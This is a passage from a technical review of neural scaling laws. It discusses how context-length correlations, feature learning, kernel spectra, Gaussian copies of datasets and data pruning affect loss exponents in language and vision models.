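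Direct evidence supports the assumption of fast learning in one case. For GPT-2-style models trained on TinyStories, the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached their limits faster than $T^{-0.185}$. The exact rates are uncertain because each limit was chosen to make the log-log plot as straight as possible.

The experiments cover a narrow range of distances. Even with the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. On WikiText, the correlations follow a broken power law, and the fitted $\beta$ applies only up to a distance of about 32. That estimate is based on six distances, and the central value of $\gamma$ for WikiText is based on three context lengths. The theory implies that the loss exponent for WikiText should change once there is enough data to make longer contexts usable. Nobody has tested the formula on trillions of tokens and contexts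 of 100,000 tokens or more, the conditions that matter for the largest language models.

A random walk has no long-range structure. The next node depends only on the current one, so $H_n$ stops falling at $n = 1$ and longer contexts don't help. The theory therefore doesn't explain the scaling laws that Barkeshli and colleagues found on random walks, and language models may have scaling laws for different reasons on different data.

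### Why fixed features would learn more slowly

The one-hot spectrum of text has $\alpha$ near zero. The fixed-feature theory predicts that loss should then decline only logarithmically, but the transformers' loss followed a power law. The comparison is not quite fair, because a one-hot vector represents only one token of the context. A fixed-feature model of the whole context would need features for combinations of tokens, whose number grows exponentially with context length. With a vocabulary of 8,192, there are 550 billion possible contexts of three tokens.

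Cagnetta and colleagues therefore expect kernel methods, shallow networks and models that count strings to violate the assumption of fast learning. In their theory, such models would have a smaller loss exponent on the same text. They suggest that deep architectures may form a class whose members share the exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and differ only in their coefficients. This would support the view that the data mainly determine scaling laws, but only for architectures within the class.

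Even deep networks may not all belong to one class. In Cagnetta's earlier work on an artificial hierarchical language, transformers trained to predict the last token behaved as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks did better. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so what they learn in one place carries over to others. They could use structure whose pairwise correlations were still hidden by noise. Whether any architecture has a similar advantage on real text is unknown.

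### How feature learning changes the exponent

Trained networks also scale better than fixed features outside of text. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) found that its random feature model described networks whose features stay nearly fixed, but that networks free to change their features had substantially different exponents for compute. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), by the same researchers, gives a solvable model of this difference. As in the regression theory, the model starts with random features whose eigenvalues fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and a target whose variance at rank $i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\delta)}$. Training changes both the readout weights and the strengths of the features.

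With fixed features and plentiful parameters, the loss falls with training time $t$ as

$$L \propto t^{-s}, \qquad s = \frac{\delta}{1+\alpha}.$$

Feature learning speeds this up because the features that help with the task grow stronger during training. They grow at a rate roughly proportional to the remaining loss. If the loss falls as $t^{-a}$ with $a < 1$, adding up this growth gives a strength proportional to $t^{1-a}$. Training for a time $t$ then achieves as much as training fixed features for a time proportional to $t^{2-a}$, so

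$$a = s\,(2-a), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{2s}{1+s}.$$

If $s$ is above 1, the loss falls so quickly that the total growth stays bounded and the exponent remains $s$. Feature learning therefore improves the exponent only for hard targets, those with $s < 1$. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real tasks are usually hard in this sense. The evenly spread target is always hard, because its $s$ equals $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is below 1.

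For an evenly spread target with $\alpha = 0.5$, feature learning raises the exponent for training time from ⅓ to ½, so halving the loss takes four times as much training instead of eight. The exponent for model size stays at ½ because the model can only reweight and combine the $N$ features it started with. If compute is proportional to $N$ times the training time $t$, the best use of compute is to increase $t$ in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^{1.5}$. The loss then falls as compute to the power $-0.25$ instead of $-0.2$.

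Bordelon and colleagues tested the exponent in four-layer networks that learned functions of an angle. The networks received the angle as a point on a circle, so their inputs had two features of equal variance, and the covariance spectrum of the inputs can't predict the exponent. The exponent depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the network's initial kernel and the amplitudes of the target's Fourier components fall with frequency. For ReLU networks, the kernel eigenvalues fall as $k^{-2}$. If the target's amplitude at frequency $k$ is $1/k$, then $s = ½$, and feature learning should raise the exponent to ⅔. The measured curves closely followed the formula as the researchers varied the target and the activation function.

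On an enlarged MNIST of a million generated digits, convolutional networks also followed the predicted exponent. On CIFAR-5M, an enlarged CIFAR-10, they followed it at first but later improved faster than predicted. In the theory, features combine only linearly, which may be why it underestimates the later improvement. It also assumes squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, while language models use cross-entropy and Adam.

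These results weaken the claim that data alone determine the exponent. The same data and architecture give different exponents depending on whether the features can change. In the circle experiments, changing the activation function also changed the exponent, because it changed the eigenvalues of the initial kernel.

### Which eigenvalues do trained networks use?

Measuring the kernel of a large network directly is usually too expensive. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a cheaper way to track which eigenvalues drive learning. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a small change to the weights affects the outputs for two inputs. Let $p_k$ be the share of the kernel's total eigenvalue in direction $k$, and $c_k$ the share of the current error signal along that direction. The spectral position is

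$$\sum_k c_k\,p_k,$$

the average eigenvalue share, weighted by where errors remain. With two directions that hold 90% and 10% of the total, the spectral position is 0.9 if all the remaining error lies along the first and 0.1 if it all lies along the second. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid computing the kernel by dividing the squared gradient of the loss by two other quantities, the squared error signal and the network's overall sensitivity to its weights.

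They trained Llama 2 models of several sizes on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5M images. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off early in small models but kept falling in larger ones, which also reached lower losses. One would expect this pattern if larger networks learn from smaller eigenvalues. Vision transformers showed the same ordering by size under a scaling rule designed to keep the strength of feature learning constant across widths.

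Feature learning appears to help. When Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer, models with pretrained features reached lower spectral positions than models with random ones. The overall sensitivity to the weights also grew in fully trained models, which offset about a factor of ten of the slowdown from small eigenvalues, but this sensitivity stayed constant when the features were random and frozen.

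A network can have a low spectral position without learning from the tail of its spectrum. If a kernel has $K$ equal eigenvalues, the position is $1/K$ wherever the errors lie. At the start of training in a random feature model, the position is inversely proportional to the participation ratio, so a flatter spectrum lowers it before the model has learned anything. Larger networks or pretrained features might have lower positions partly because their kernels have flatter spectra. The measurements also concern the network's own changing kernel, so they don't show that the data's covariance spectrum controls learning.

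### Would matching the covariance reproduce the loss curve?

Another argument is that if the covariance spectrum is enough to produce the loss curve, we can learn little from the power law about what makes trained networks capable. Artificial data with the same covariance as natural language would then produce the same curve, even if it contained no grammar, facts or reasoning. A large model trained on this data would improve as the scaling law predicts but have no useful abilities.

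The first step is correct for linear regression, whose loss depends only on the covariance, the target weights and the label noise. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) pursues a similar goal for kernel regression. But covariance does not determine the loss of a model that can use combinations of inputs. For example, a string might have two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Every pair of bits is independent, so the covariance is the same as for three coin flips. A model that learns the rule predicts the third bit perfectly and averages ⅔ of a bit of loss per position, while no model can average less than 1 bit on coin flips.

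The same problem arises in Cagnetta and colleagues' formula. The exponent $\beta$ is a second-order statistic, computed from pairs of tokens, but $\gamma$ depends on all the information that $n$ tokens jointly carry about the next one. Two texts could have the same pairwise correlations but different entropies, and therefore different loss curves. The exponents also changed across the series of datasets from bigrams to web text, as the text gained structure beyond neighbouring pairs.

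The conclusion about abilities is more likely to be right than the argument for it. A model would not become useful just because its loss fell on structureless text, as the example of random typing suggests. Even on real text, the training loss does not always predict performance on later tasks, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes.

Images also contain information that covariance does not capture. Batterman and Woodward turned every pixel in MNIST images black or white and calculated how often two pixels a given distance apart were both white. They then repeated the calculation with a third pixel at a fixed offset. The three-pixel maps for different digits looked much more distinct than the two-pixel maps. This is only a visual comparison, with no measure of how accurately either map identifies a digit.

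They also argue, mistakenly, that the power-law spectra of image datasets show the need for statistics beyond the covariance, because uncorrelated Gaussian data have flat spectra. Levi and Oz's other Gaussian data also have a power-law spectrum, and a Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its mean and covariance, so a spectrum can't show whether such structure exists.

### Networks trained on Gaussian copies

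A more direct test is to keep only the means and covariances of a real dataset and see what a network can still learn. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) did this for CIFAR-10 in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They fitted a Gaussian to each of the ten classes and drew artificial images from it. They also made more realistic copies of the dataset with two kinds of image generator. They trained a ResNet18 on each copy and tested it on real images throughout training.

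| Training images | What they preserve of each class | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copies | mean and covariance | about 50 |
| Images from adversarial networks | mean, covariance and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | the most higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of one pass through CIFAR-10, and full training took 200 passes. Covariance was therefore enough only at the very start of training. The same order appeared in a vision transformer and in a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, so random starting weights do not explain it. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) also supports the view that networks learn simple statistics first.

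The importance of higher-order structure depends on the network. A two-layer fully connected network ended up more accurate on real images after training on the Gaussian copies than on the adversarial ones. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that accurate means and covariances matter more to such a simple network than the higher-order structure the generators add.

These copies contain more information than the covariance spectrum of a whole dataset, because each class has its own mean and covariance, which a network can use to tell the classes apart. If a single Gaussian generated the images for all ten classes, the images would have the same overall spectrum as CIFAR-10, but a network trained on them could only guess their labels.

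Refinetti and colleagues explain the order of learning with a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Early in training, its weights point along the difference $m$ between the class means. They then turn towards

$$w \propto C_w^{-1} m,$$

where $C_w$ is the covariance within the classes. For example, if the means differ equally along two uncorrelated features but the second has four times the variance, the second gets a quarter of the weight. Later, fourth-order statistics turn the weights towards the best boundary. In their example, each class fills a rectangle, and a neuron trained on the real points eventually makes no errors. A neuron trained on Gaussian copies stops at the second stage.

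The image experiments track accuracy during training and do not measure how loss scales with the amount of data. The single-neuron experiment gives some evidence about scaling. With few samples, the neuron did equally well whether it trained on the rectangles or on their Gaussian copies. With more samples, the two results began to differ, and the exponent of the learning curve changed at roughly the same sample size. In this small example, at least, an exponent measured while covariance is sufficient would not predict the rest of the curve. For images or text, the direct test would be to train networks on growing samples of real data and of Gaussian copies, test each on new data from its own source, and compare the loss exponents.

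### Choosing which examples to keep

All the learning curves so far assume that training examples arrive at random. Choosing the examples can change the curve. Suppose a model has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a random number labeled by whether it lies above the threshold. With $T$ random examples, the remaining uncertainty is proportional to $1/T$. But only the closest example on each side of the threshold matters. Someone who already knew roughly where the threshold was could keep just those two out of a million examples and lose no accuracy.

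*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) develops this idea, known as data pruning. In theory, a good enough ranking of the examples can make the error fall exponentially with the number kept. In experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the error fell faster than a power law. The paper also compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and introduced one that needs little compute and no labels. It performed about as well as the best methods that use labels.

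Pruning reduces the number of examples needed for training, but someone still has to collect and rank the larger pool. This gain does not prove that higher-order statistics control scaling, because discarding examples can also change the covariance of those that remain.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* stressed that the improvement from pruning depends on a high-quality ranking of examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) later argued that methods that score each example and keep the best are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less. In its experiments, performance dropped sharply in this range, where the largest gains over a power law were expected.

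*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the optimal filtering rate for language models' training data changes predictably with scale, even when models never see the same text twice. Earlier work on models trained on images and captions had found that larger models do better with less aggressive filtering when data are scarce. The best filter in a small experiment may therefore be wrong for a large model. The paper also cites earlier evidence that each dataset has its own scaling slope and irreducible loss, so a comparison at one size may not show which dataset will be better at another.
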